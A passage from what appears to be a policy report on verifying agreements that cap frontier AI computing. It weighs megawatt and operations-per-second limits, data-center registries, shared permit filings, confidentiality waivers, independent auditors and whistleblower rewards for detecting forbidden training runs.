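| Keep total computing below a cap | Growth at new sites | Rented chips and upgrades at old sites |
| Run no training above 10²⁷ operations | Whether a developer has a large enough site | Existing clusters |
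| Use existing chips only to serve users | Almost nothing | The chips are already installed |

A promise about construction should specify whether it means facility power or IT power, because the difference could be well over 100 MW at a 500 MW site. It should also say when a breach occurs. If applying for a permit counts, a developer could break its promise with a project it never builds. But rivals may have to wait years to object if a breach occurs only when the chips are running. The start of construction is a reasonable compromise, since satellites can confirm it.

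A limit in megawatts would also encourage developers to stay just below it, as emissions thresholds do. A developer could build five 99 MW sites under a 100 MW limit and link them. The agreement would need a rule for adding up the power of sites that share an owner or a network. Air regulators have a similar rule for equipment on adjoining land, but it would not cover data centers 50 km apart.

The developers could limit computing speed instead. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, with caps of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. In 8-bit arithmetic, these correspond to about 5,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 and 50 MW. Outsiders can usually find a 50 MW site, but not usually a 5 MW one. A single building at Abilene would exceed both caps.

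### What the developers could add

Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which operators report their data centers to a regulator, perhaps starting at 1 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries voluntarily disclose their major sites before an agreement takes effect. They also note that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, which makes it easier to share. With either list, outsiders could search filings for data centers that had been left out, which is much easier than working out from scratch what everyone is building.

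Declarations would also make the power figures in filings more useful. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. A large surplus could mean undeclared chips, although a mixture of old and new hardware would make the comparison less precise. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting data centers during construction to check the design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could start with the building plans already on file with a city.

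The American cases suggest further measures, but these are inferences from how the filings work, and nobody has tested them in an agreement. Developers could send each other a copy of every application for a large site on the day they submit it, including applications by subsidiaries, landlords and power suppliers. They could also exchange lists of their shell companies and code names. A cheat could leave out an application, but if a rival later found it, the omission itself would break the agreement, whatever the site was for. False alarms would also become rarer, because honest developers would already have identified their sites. If the chance of a false alarm in the basic example fell from 5% to 1%, a find would raise the probability of cheating to 79% instead of 42%.

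Developers could also waive confidentiality for a few facts, such as peak demand, the planned start date and the name of the tenant. Banning NDAs, as Public Citizen proposes, would still leave trade secrets protected, but a company's waiver would lift that protection for those facts. At Hyperion, a waiver would have let outsiders see Meta's peak demand. One company's waiver would not cover secrets that belong to its utility, landlord or chip supplier.

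Developers have commercial reasons to keep their expansion plans secret, and antitrust law can restrict competitors' sharing of them. An independent auditor could instead receive the complete files and tell the other developers only whether a site exceeds the limit.

These filings would not reveal a forbidden run on chips that a developer already had, but people who worked on the run could. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests paying them to come forward. It bases the idea on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A run would have many potential witnesses; Meta, for example, credited 529 contributors on its Llama 3 models, according to Baker and colleagues. The number of witnesses could shrink as AI takes over more of the work.
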